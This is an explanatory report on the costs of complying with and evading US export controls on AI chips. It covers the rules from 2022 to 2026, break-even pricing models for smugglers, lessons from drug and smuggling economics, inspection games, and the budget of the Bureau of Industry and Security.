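# Comparing the cost of compliance with the cost of evasion for AI compute controls

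## What AI compute controls are and who pays for them

AI compute controls are rules that limit who may buy, hold or rent the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, or that require firms to report the use of such chips. The best-known examples are the export controls that the United States has applied to China since October 2022. Under export controls, a seller who wants to ship a listed product to a listed country must first apply for a government licence, which may be refused. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce, runs the system and decides on licences.

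Lawful firms bear a compliance cost, which covers lawyers, customer checks, testing and lost sales. Governments bear an enforcement cost, which covers licensing, monitoring, investigation and prosecution. People who obtain controlled computing unlawfully bear an evasion cost, which is the amount they pay above the ordinary price plus the risk of losing the goods or going to prison. An analyst needs all three figures, because a control that burdens lawful firms heavily and evaders hardly at all is poor value. These costs arise at different stages between a chip's design and its use.

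### From designer to renting customer

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and pay other companies to make them. Before selling a chip abroad, the designer has to work out whether it exceeds the US performance limits and, if it does, apply to BIS for a licence. Diversion, the movement of lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them, hardly arises at this stage because the chips haven't been sold yet. The designer can, however, change the product. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a series of chips that Nvidia modified in response to the controls. A chip that stays under the limits may weaken the control, but selling it is lawful, so an estimate of evasion cost should not include its price.

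The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, and often to a separate firm that packages and tests them. A customer barred from having advanced chips could order them made to its own design. It would then have controlled computing without diversion in the strict sense, since there was never a lawful sale. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on the checks that foundries and packagers must make. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS presumes certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips if it has not approved or authorised their designer. The foundry or packager then has to overcome that presumption.

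Server makers build the chips into computers. The US rules cover computers that contain controlled chips as well as the chips themselves, so a server maker that exports needs a licence wherever a chip seller would, and has to check its customers. Diversion in the strict sense is possible from this stage on, because a finished server can change hands several times.

Distributors resell the servers, freight forwarders move them, and banks handle the payments. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (February 2026) describes three US criminal cases over AI chips, and in all three the accused were intermediaries like these, not chip designers or foundries. Officials learn of such cases from end-use checks (visits to the stated user of the goods), cargo detained at ports, and whistleblowers. BIS pursues civil violations, and the Justice Department handles criminal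 ones when it has evidence of knowing or wilful misconduct.

The chips end up in a data centre, whose operator decides who uses them and may still resell them. Remote access means using chips in another place over a network, usually by renting them. No goods move, so there is nothing to divert, and the relevant facts are who the customer is and who owns it. US rules left remote access largely unrestricted until November 2026. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that rented chips in a third country before the new rule was therefore generally acting lawfully, and its rent was not an evasion cost. The legal status of some earlier arrangements is less certain,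 and Morrison Foerster describes several of BIS's current assertions about it as "contestable".

At almost every step, a private company makes the first check. The foundry vets the designer, the server maker vets the distributor, the data centre vets its tenants, and BIS then checks on them. When BIS orders a foundry to investigate its customers, the work appears in the foundry's budget as a compliance cost. If BIS's own inspectors did the same work, it would count as an enforcement cost. Counting only government spending therefore understates the cost of this kind of control.

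### The US rules, from October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created new list entries for high-performance chips and computers containing them, and required a licence to export either to China. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means refusal. It gave military reasons for the controls, stating that China was using such computing for weapons design, battlefield decisions and surveillance.

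A year later BIS tightened the limits because chips just below them were still useful for training advanced AI, as Export Compliance Daily reported. The October 2023 version uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS combined TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that designers could not avoid the limit by making small but very efficient chips. The strictest tier starts at 4,800 TPP. A second tier covers chips from 2,400 TPP if they meet a modest density threshold, and denser chips from 1,600 TPP. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to firms anywhere with a Chinese parent company.

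The same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), contains the agency's replies to 43 public comments on the first rule. The comments are an early record of what firms thought compliance would cost them. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule and that other firms would "over-comply", giving up legitimate trade out of caution. Another said that the rule touched tens of millions of items, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling. BIS disagreed that the rule was too complex, though it did simplify the calculations. The commenters had good reason to exaggerate. Still, over-compliance is a real cost, and it is hard to estimate because there are no invoices for sales that exporters never attempt.

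In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The rule exempted the United States and 18 partner countries, limited total computing power for most others, and kept the presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records objections from chip and AI executives and from European Union officials. Firms did not have to comply with the licensing requirements until May 15, 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Any money firms had already spent preparing for it was a compliance cost that produced no control.

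The Trump administration shifted to controlling individual products. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 in China would require a licence. Nvidia had built the chip for the Chinese market, and its TPP of about 2,370 was just below the 2,400 threshold. In August, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

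The much stronger H200 followed. Under a rule that appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to certify, among other things:

- that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
- that exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received, measured in TPP;
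- that an independent US laboratory will test every shipment, if only by sampling.

The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. BIS put the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours.

Although Washington permitted these sales, Beijing restricted imports of the same chips to reduce its dependence on US technology. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Nvidia's missing Chinese revenue has at least two possible causes, US export controls and Chinese import restrictions, so estimates that attribute all of it to US controls may overstate the cost of compliance.

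The most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). The rule requires a licence when chips go to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies there if BIS receives the required reports. The rule gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption about unapproved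 designers, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS abandoned plans to apply it.

### Why the evidence is mostly American and about China

Few governments can impose such controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described the United States and a few democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to chipmaking. That is less true now that the Chinese company Huawei has developed its own Ascend AI chips, which BIS considers a product of violations of US controls. US law also applies well outside US territory. It covers resale by foreign persons, as well as foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of US content or come from factories using certain US technology. BIS can therefore regulate a chip that a Taiwanese company makes and a Malaysian data centre buys.

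European governments have weaker tools. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the European Commission is still seeking the authority to control exports of key technologies such as semiconductors, and that all 27 member states would have to agree. The Netherlands blocks exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines, but that control reveals little about what it costs to police the chips themselves.

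The public record covers the US side better than the Chinese side. The US government publishes its rules, its replies to industry and its criminal charges, and Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders, but much of what outsiders know about China's import limits comes from anonymous sources who talk to reporters. The figures also describe a single buyer, China, which is large and rich and has its own chip industry, so they may be a poor guide to the cost of controls on a smaller country or of a worldwide requirement to report computing use.

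### Economic terms and units

Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of units, and marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Suppose a school hires a 50-seat bus for $500 and fills it. The average cost is $10 per child. Adding the fiftieth child cost almost nothing, but adding a fifty-first would cost $500 because the school would need a second bus. Compliance costs can be just as uneven. The first licence application may require a new legal department, and the second only a few hours of that department's time. The average cost from one period can therefore be a very poor estimate of what the next tightening of a rule will cost.

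A chip's price premium is the difference between its price in the restricted market and its price elsewhere. Similarly, a bottle of water that costs $1 in a supermarket might cost $4 inside a stadium, a premium of $3. Part of that premium covers expenses, such as getting the bottles through security, and the rest is profit that the stall earns because spectators cannot go elsewhere. Economists call this profit a scarcity rent. The premium on chips also includes both expenses and scarcity rent, so an analyst cannot treat all of it as the cost of evasion.

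Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one per cent. If petrol prices rise by 10 per cent and drivers buy 3 per cent less, the elasticity is −0.3. If buyers of diverted chips respond to price in the same way, enforcement that raises the price of those chips by 10 per cent will reduce the number they buy by only 3 per cent.

A transfer is money that changes hands without using up resources. A $50 parking fine leaves the driver poorer and the city richer by the same amount, but an afternoon spent contesting it uses up the driver's time. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the US government takes its 25 per cent share of H200 sales to China as an import tariff, when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing before they go on to China. (Federal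 law forbids fees in connection with export licences, and the service calls it debatable whether that ban covers the tariff.) If customs officers valued the chips at Nvidia's selling price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales came to about $600 million. That was a cost to Nvidia or its customers, but the United States and its trading partners as a group lost only the resources used in the testing, the detour and the paperwork.

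Analysts also need a common unit, since a shipment may mix strong chips with weak ones. They use the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, each with a TPP of about 15,800. By this measure, 100,000 H20s amount to about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The remote access rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude because it counts only TPP. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and so counts as one H100-equivalent, but its faster memory makes it better for many AI tasks. BIS evidently knows this, since it set a separate limit on memory bandwidth in the H200 rule.

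## Defining the two cost curves and the test that compares them

The comparison uses two cost curves. The compliance curve shows what lawful firms and governments spend as a control becomes stricter. The evasion curve shows what evaders spend per chip as they divert more chips. The curves have different horizontal axes, so a point where they cross on a chart has no meaning. They are connected because spending on checks makes each diverted chip more expensive, and buyers then buy fewer of them. The test is whether the diversion prevented is worth the money spent on checks.

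### Choices to make before collecting numbers

Evaders buy, ship and lose whole chips, so the chip is the natural unit for the cost of evasion. H100-equivalents are better for measuring how much computing power a country has obtained. For rented computing, the unit is an hour of use. A $40,000 chip that runs continuously for four years provides about 35,000 hours of use, so it costs roughly $1.14 per hour before electricity and staff. If it sits idle half the time, each hour of use costs twice as much.

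Mixing units creates false disagreements. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. The median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI computing research group Epoch AI, is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Because the estimates use different units and cover different periods, we can't tell from these two numbers how far they conflict.

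The period measured matters because the market is growing fast. Epoch AI (2026) found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents made up about six times as large a share of the world's new computing in 2024 as in 2026. The period's length also changes the apparent cost of compliance, because a firm that sets up a screening department in the first year of a rule looks heavily burdened in a one-year study and much less so in a five-year one.

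The analyst also has to decide whose costs count. Money that a Chinese buyer wastes on evasion might be a benefit to the US government, since the buyer can't spend it on more chips. For the world as a whole it is a loss, at least to the extent that it uses up labour and equipment. Fines and tariffs are transfers between the parties, so they cancel out in a worldwide total but not in a national one.

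Every cost needs a baseline, a description of what would have happened without the control. If a distributor would have screened its customers anyway because of sanctions law, the screening isn't a cost of compute controls. The baseline for lost sales is harder to set, since nobody can observe how much Nvidia would have sold with only Beijing's import restrictions in place. Sometimes the right baseline is an earlier version of the rules. For the remote access rule of November 2026, it should be the rules of October 2026, not a world that never had export controls.

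### Three questions that people confuse

The private calculation is whether one firm gains by evading, and it applies to careless distributors as well as to smugglers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with data protection, gives a simple version in which a firm complies if compliance costs less than the probability of detection multiplied by the sum of the fine and the other losses. Suppose proper customer checks cost a distributor $1 million a year, and skipping them carries a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million fine and $5 million in lost business. The expected loss is $750,000, so skipping the checks is cheaper. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss rises to $1.5 million, and doing the checks is cheaper.

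To judge whether more enforcement is worthwhile, an analyst needs its marginal cost. Suppose an agency and the firms it regulates spend $50 million a year and prevent the diversion of 50,000 chips, an average of $1,000 per chip. Another $10 million would prevent only 1,000 more diversions, at $10,000 each. If the government values each prevented diversion at $5,000, the existing programme is worth its cost, but the extra $10 million is not. The value of a prevented diversion is a judgement about security, so analysts often report only the cost per prevented diversion and let officials decide whether it is too high.

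To judge whether a control is worth its total cost, an analyst has to compare all its security benefits with the combined cost of lost sales, compliance, licensing, prosecution and whatever evasion costs the analyst has decided to include. The economist Gary Becker took this approach to crime in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay. He looked for the level of enforcement that minimises society's total loss, which is made up of the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted", and the answer is rarely zero because catching the last offender costs too much.

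Any combination of answers is possible. A control may keep most chips out even if evasion is very profitable for the few who manage it, so smugglers' profits don't prove that the control has failed. A control that costs lawful firms billions and adds little security may still have such a small inspection budget that another dollar of inspection would be excellent value.

### The evader's break-even price

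Suppose an evader buys a chip at its ordinary price, P, and spends c on operating costs such as transport and intermediaries' fees. The evader also faces an expected penalty, F, the average punishment per chip expressed in money. The expected outlay is P + c + F, and the evader bears it whether or not the chip arrives.

The interception rate, p, is the share of diverted chips that authorities stop before they reach the buyer. A chip therefore arrives with probability 1 − p, and only then does the evader receive the sale price, V. The evader breaks even when expected revenue equals expected outlay:

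(1 − p) × V = P + c + F

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the break-even price:

V = (P + c + F) / (1 − p)

If P = $40,000, c = $5,000, F = 0 and p = 10 per cent, then V = $45,000 / 0.9 = $50,000. Buying and moving ten chips costs $450,000 and nine arrive, so each of the nine has to bring in $50,000. The evasion cost is $10,000 per delivered chip, made up of $5,000 in operating cost and a $5,000 share of the money lost on the tenth chip.

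Each extra percentage point of interception raises the break-even price by more than the last. The price is $45,000 if authorities stop nothing, $56,250 if they stop a fifth of the chips and $90,000 if they stop half. Raising the interception rate from 10 to 11 per cent adds about $560, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent adds about $1,840. At a 10 per cent rate, a measure that adds $1,000 to operating costs raises the break-even price by $1,111, about as much as two extra percentage points of interception. An agency that can't search many more shipments may still be able to make each one more expensive.

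*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) uses nearly the same formula for illegal drugs, multiplying the penalty a supplier faces if caught by the chance of being caught in the act. For chips, it is safer to define F as the whole expected penalty, because prosecutors may charge people years after the goods arrive. If the people responsible for one chip in five eventually face a punishment worth $20,000 per chip, F is $4,000 and the break-even price becomes $54,444, even though the interception rate is still 10 per cent.

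The formula leaves out several things that would raise the price. It has no term for delay, although a chip that arrives six months late has lost part of its useful life. It also treats evaders as indifferent to risk, but a small operator who could lose everything in one seizure, or who fears prison, will want more than the average loss as compensation. Finally, V is only the lowest price at which evasion pays. If buyers are desperate and few people can supply them, the market price will exceed V by an amount called scarcity rent.

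### How each curve changes with volume

Compliance costs per order usually fall at first as the number of orders grows. If a screening team costs $2 million a year, plus $500 for each order it checks, the cost per order is $2,500 for 1,000 orders and $700 for 10,000. Staff also learn which orders need attention. But when a government makes the control stricter, costs tend to rise, because the rule reaches smaller firms without such a team and more ordinary products that somebody has to classify.

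Enforcement costs behave similarly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), on international AI agreements, points out that enforcement becomes more expensive as the compute threshold falls, because more actors can then break the rules. In Becker's model, the cost of enforcement rises with the number of offences and the share of them that end in conviction. He cites an American estimate that police and courts spent about $500 per reported offence on seven major felonies in 1965. He reasons that if costs rise with volume, dealing with one more offence would cost at least that much. An agency's average cost per case is then a minimum for the cost of the next one, although an agency with idle staff could handle it for less.

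Evasion has set-up costs too, and larger volumes spread them over more chips. Experience may also reduce c. But a larger operation involves more people and goods, which gives authorities more chances to notice it. The table uses invented numbers: a set-up cost of $1 million, a further $3,000 per chip, and an interception rate that rises with volume. The ordinary price is again $40,000 and the expected penalty is zero.

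| Chips shipped | Operating cost per chip | Interception rate | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $13,000 | 5% | $55,789 |
| 500 | $5,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| 2,000 | $3,500 | 25% | $58,000 |

The curve falls and then rises. Marginal cost rises faster than the average because additional chips also increase the risk to those the evader would have shipped anyway. Moving from 500 to 2,000 chips costs another $64.5 million and delivers 1,050 more, or about $61,400 per extra chip delivered. Nobody has published enough data to draw this curve for real operations, and even its shape is uncertain. If exposure grows slowly with volume, cost per chip could keep falling over the whole observed range.

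Compliance spending also moves this curve. The policy paper *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concedes that someone could evade any single check, but argues that each one adds cost and friction and that these compound. Suppose one check stops 10 per cent of diverted chips and a second, independent check stops 10 per cent of the rest. Together they stop 19 per cent, and the break-even price in the basic example rises from $50,000 to $55,556. If the checks aren't independent, for example because both rely on the same document, whoever gets past one will probably get past the other, and the second check will add compliance cost without raising the cost of evasion much.

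### What economists have learned from crime and smuggling

The idea that evaders compare costs and gains comes from Becker, who assumed that people commit an offence when its expected benefit to them exceeds what they could get by spending their time and money on something else. Offenders, in his account, have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker also noted a common opinion among judges that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence does. The break-even formula can't reproduce that difference, because doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect on F as doubling its size. Becker's basic model also leaves out the effect of enforcement on the price of the illegal good, which is central for chips.

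*A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973) extended this work to trade. It showed that smuggling can leave a country worse off when it exists alongside legal imports in a competitive market. Economists had been inclined to think that smuggling might do some good because it avoids a harmful tax. But in such a market the shop price still includes the tariff, so consumers gain nothing. The government loses revenue, and smugglers use resources that legal traders would not have needed.

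Under the US terms for H200 sales, a 25 per cent tariff on a $40,000 chip brings the lawful price to $50,000, the same as the break-even price in the example above. The buyer pays the same either way, but $10,000 of the lawful price is a transfer to the US Treasury, while the evader spends $10,000 on operations and lost chips. (If customs officers confiscate a chip and sell it, the world still has the chip, so that part of the evader's loss is a transfer too.) Bhagwati and Hansen's model covers ordinary goods and has no term for the military value of keeping a product away from a particular buyer. A country might accept a good deal of waste to gain that military value. However, more enforcement can reduce welfare even in trade models, as it can in a later one by Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, which they found consistent with evidence on cigarette smuggling in the United States between 1975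 and 1982.

Drug markets supply most of the evidence on how enforcement affects prices. In *Risks and Prices*, Reuter and Kleiman (1986) argued that dealers pass on to customers the costs of enforcement, including compensation for the risk of prison, which is similar to the extra pay miners get for dangerous work. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) revisit the theory in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*. They explain that if police seize a third of all drugs, suppliers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that customers consume, which is the 1 / (1 − p) in the break-even formula. They attribute 24 per cent of cocaine's retail price in 1990 to the risk of prison and 33 per cent to the risk of violence. Setting F to zero, as in the basic example, would be badly wrong for cocaine and may be wrong for chips.

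Cocaine prices were hard to reconcile with the theory. Caulkins and Reuter judge that a cocaine seller's risk of prison in the United States was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price was only a quarter as high. They conclude that prohibition with modest enforcement keeps prices far above those of a legal market, and that further enforcement adds little once a mass market exists. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and also found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices further, though they stress that the studies are few and have serious problems. Reuter and Kleiman's model compares settled markets. It is of little use for a market in which demand is growing very fast or suppliers are still learning, which fairly describes the market for AI chips.

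Interception also hurts chip evaders more than cocaine traffickers, because replacing a lost shipment costs them a larger share of the final price. Cocaine leaves Colombia at about 1 per cent of its retail price, whereas in the basic example the ordinary price of the chip is 80 per cent of what the evader must charge. Drug economists disagree about whether a price rise early in the chain adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage to the final price. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of heroin that costs $50,000 per kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. A $25,000 increase at the border raises the street price by about 5 per cent on the first view and by 50 per cent on the second. The dispute matters much less for chips because the early price is already most of the final one. If P rises from $40,000 to $50,000, the break-even price becomes $61,111 if operating costs stay fixed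 and $62,500 if they rise in proportion.

### When enforcement raises spending on evasion

Becker, Murphy and Grossman asked what happens to total spending on an illegal good when enforcement makes it more expensive. If demand is inelastic, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise reduces the quantity bought by less than 1 per cent, total spending goes up. Suppliers in a competitive market earn no more than their costs, including compensation for risk, so the extra spending means that more resources go into supplying the good, even though people consume less of it.

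Suppose buyers take 100,000 diverted chips at $50,000 each, a total of $5 billion, and enforcement raises the price by 10 per cent to $55,000. With an elasticity of −0.5 they buy 95,000 chips and spend $5.23 billion. With an elasticity of −1.5 they buy 85,000 and spend $4.68 billion.

This needs adapting for chips, since most of that money is the ordinary price of the hardware. The cost of evasion is only the part of each chip's price above $40,000, which initially totals $1 billion. After the price rise it is $15,000 per chip, and the total rises to $1.43 billion with the lower elasticity and $1.28 billion with the higher one. When evasion cost is only a fifth of the final price, a small increase in it reduces total spending on evasion only if the elasticity is more negative than −5. The distinction hardly matters for cocaine because producing the drug costs so little. For chips, an analyst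 should expect successful enforcement to raise spending on evasion, so such a rise is poor evidence of failure.

Becker and colleagues conclude that with an elasticity of about −0.5, which they regard as typical of the estimates for drugs, a war on drugs makes sense only if the harm to others is more than twice the value to users. By the same rule, enforcement for a $40,000 chip would make sense only if one more chip in the wrong hands did more than $80,000 of harm. But they count the user's benefit and the supplier's costs, and the US government may not want to count either for a Chinese military laboratory and its suppliers. Leaving out those items makes enforcement much easier to justify. Becker and colleagues also find that a tax could reduce consumption more cheaply than a ban. That works when the aim is less consumption overall, but a buyer in China who paid a tax on an H200 would still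 have the chip.

Their advice on whom to target applies better to chips. When suppliers have different costs, enforcement should concentrate on marginal suppliers, the ones who would quit if costs rose slightly, because they set the market price. Efficient suppliers with a large profit margin will absorb the extra cost and carry on. Authorities rarely know which suppliers are marginal, though Becker and colleagues suggest that these tend to be smaller, younger and financially weaker. For chips, though, if a few large operations account for most of the volume, stopping one might matter more than discouraging many small ones, particularly if nobody can quickly replace it.

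Becker and colleagues also allow evaders to respond to enforcement by spending more to avoid it, which raises c and lowers p in the break-even formula. An analyst who assumes that doubling the inspection budget doubles p and leaves c unchanged will probably overstate the effect. Becker and colleagues don't model an inspector who responds in turn.

### Inspection games

In an inspection game, the inspector wants to inspect only when the evader is breaking the rules, and the evader wants to break them only when the inspector isn't inspecting. Each side could exploit a fixed choice by the other, so in equilibrium both act at random, with probabilities that leave the opponent indifferent between its options.

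*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard inspection game. Suppose a violation is worth $10,000 to the evader and the punishment is $50,000. An inspection costs $1,000, and one that catches a violation is worth $20,000 to the inspector. The evader is indifferent between violating and complying when the chance of inspection is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20 per cent. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of a violation is 1,000 / 20,000, or 5 per cent.

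If the punishment doubles to $100,000, the equilibrium violation rate stays at 5 per cent and the inspection rate falls to 10 per cent. The harsher penalty lets the inspector check less often, which offsets its deterrent effect. In this model, a government that wants fewer violations has to make inspections cheaper or reward inspectors more for what they find. The break-even formula suggests that harsher penalties also work, because a larger F always raises the price. Which of the two is more accurate depends on whether the agency actually cuts inspections when violations become rarer, and an agency with a fixed budget and a long backlog probably doesn't.

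Ishikawa and Fontanari try to defend the intuition that penalties deter crime. They simulate limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better, and find that very high penalties tend to eliminate crime. When inspectors are extremely rare, however, penalties lose their effect and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start. I would not base policy on this result, because people in the model only imitate each other, so crime can never return once nobody is committing it.

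 That is a property of the simulation and not of smugglers.

Timing also matters when inspections are scarce. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and an opponent who can count the inspections used. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two quarters, and the evader plans a single violation and would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. The inspector should inspect in the first quarter with a probability of only one third, because using the inspection then leaves the evader free to violate in the second. Inspectors do better if they can credibly commit to a random schedule in advance. In this model, the evader then complies for as long as any inspections remain.

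The same reasoning applies to monitoring. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI and pay to monitor each other. With his illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a detection rate high enough to deter a country that weighs these payoffs can still be far too low to stop one that is determined to cheat.

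Gan then compares the cost of the monitoring needed for deterrence with the most the countries would accept. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement before monitoring costs. At the start, sufficient monitoring costs each of them about 0.86. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could catch up with the leader faster and monitors have less time to detect it. In this example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9, and by month 24 it costs about 1.8. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose rather than estimated. Export controls don't need China's consent, so the limit on what both countries would accept doesn't apply to them, but a fixed level of monitoring could still become inadequate as computing power grows.

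Inspection games have no market price and usually no quantity of goods, so they can't show how many chips buyers would give up if evasion became more expensive. They also require each side to know what the other stands to gain or lose. BIS might roughly know an evader's profit per chip, but it would find it harder to estimate what one more chip is worth to a laboratory that can't buy it lawfully.

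## Estimating what compliance and enforcement cost for hardware

The US government doesn't publish a total for what its compute controls cost. An analyst has to build one line by line, using budget documents for some lines, company accounts for others, and assumptions where neither exists. For physical chips, the lines are these:

| Cost | Where a figure can come from | How it changes with volume | Resource cost or transfer |
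|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff and offices | Budget requests and appropriations | Mostly fixed within a year | Resource cost |
| Licence processing | Staff hours per application | Grows with applications | Resource cost |
| Customer checks | Company records, surveys | Set-up cost, then grows with customers | Resource cost |
| Third-party testing | Laboratory quotes | Grows with the number of chips tested | Resource cost |
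| Tracking features | Engineering estimates | Mostly fixed for each chip design | Resource cost |
| Delay | Shipping dates and chip prices | Grows with chips held and time held | Resource cost |
| Lost sales | Company accounts, share prices | Grows with the demand refused | Partly a transfer to rival sellers |
| 25 per cent tariff on H200s | Customs receipts | Grows with sales | Transfer |
| Fines | Penalty announcements | Irregular | Transfer |

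Tariffs and fines can be among the largest sums in the table, so adding up every line gives a total that is much too high.

### What the US government spends

BIS had $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The committee's Democrats put that at $44 million more than in 2025, so the 2025 figure was $191 million. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million of the 2026 money. Recent commentary gives the $122 million for 2025, but Kessler gave it for 2026.

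The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal year 2027, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Enforcement would get $301 million and 669 positions of that total, and the number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. The unit that handles licences would gain only $11.7 million and 38 positions. The law firm Sheppard Mullin titled its commentary on the request *More Guards, No Guides*. Exporters who can't get a clear answer from BIS will pay their own lawyers for one, which shifts the cost from the government to them.

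An estimate of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) spending in fiscal year 2027 should start from the $235 million Congress provided for 2026. BIS had requested $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give BIS $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $414.2 million, but neither bill was law in early December 2026. Stopgap funding, which usually keeps agencies close to the previous year's level, ran until December 11, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027.

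BIS also controls exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other products, and it doesn't report how much of its budget it spends on AI chips. Its funding grew by $97 million between 2013 and 2024, and about $58 million of that came in 2022 and 2023. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, BIS used the recent money mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that protects communications supply chains. Kessler's testimony lists three large settlements, over chipmaking equipment, design software, and electronics and car software. The only case on the list about AI servers is an indictment. If AI chips took a tenth of the enforcement unit's money in 2026, the ledger entry would be $12 million, and if they took half, it would be $61 million. The estimate can't be narrowed until BIS publishes a breakdown.

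For a single new rule, an analyst can avoid this problem by counting only the extra staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) does this for a bill that would make exporters verify where their chips are. The office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That rate covers only pay and benefits. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports a request of nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support staff, or about $485,000 per position. The second rate is about twice the first, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a new rule needs licensing officers or field investigators.

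BIS's budget is fixed within any one year, so if diversion rises, the backlog grows and spending stays the same. BIS's 2026 submission put the load at 26 cases per agent, and Kessler says officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. The cost of those extra cases doesn't appear in any budget. BIS's figures also exclude the prosecutors, customs officers and FBI agents who work on the same cases, so an analyst has to estimate the cost of their time separately.

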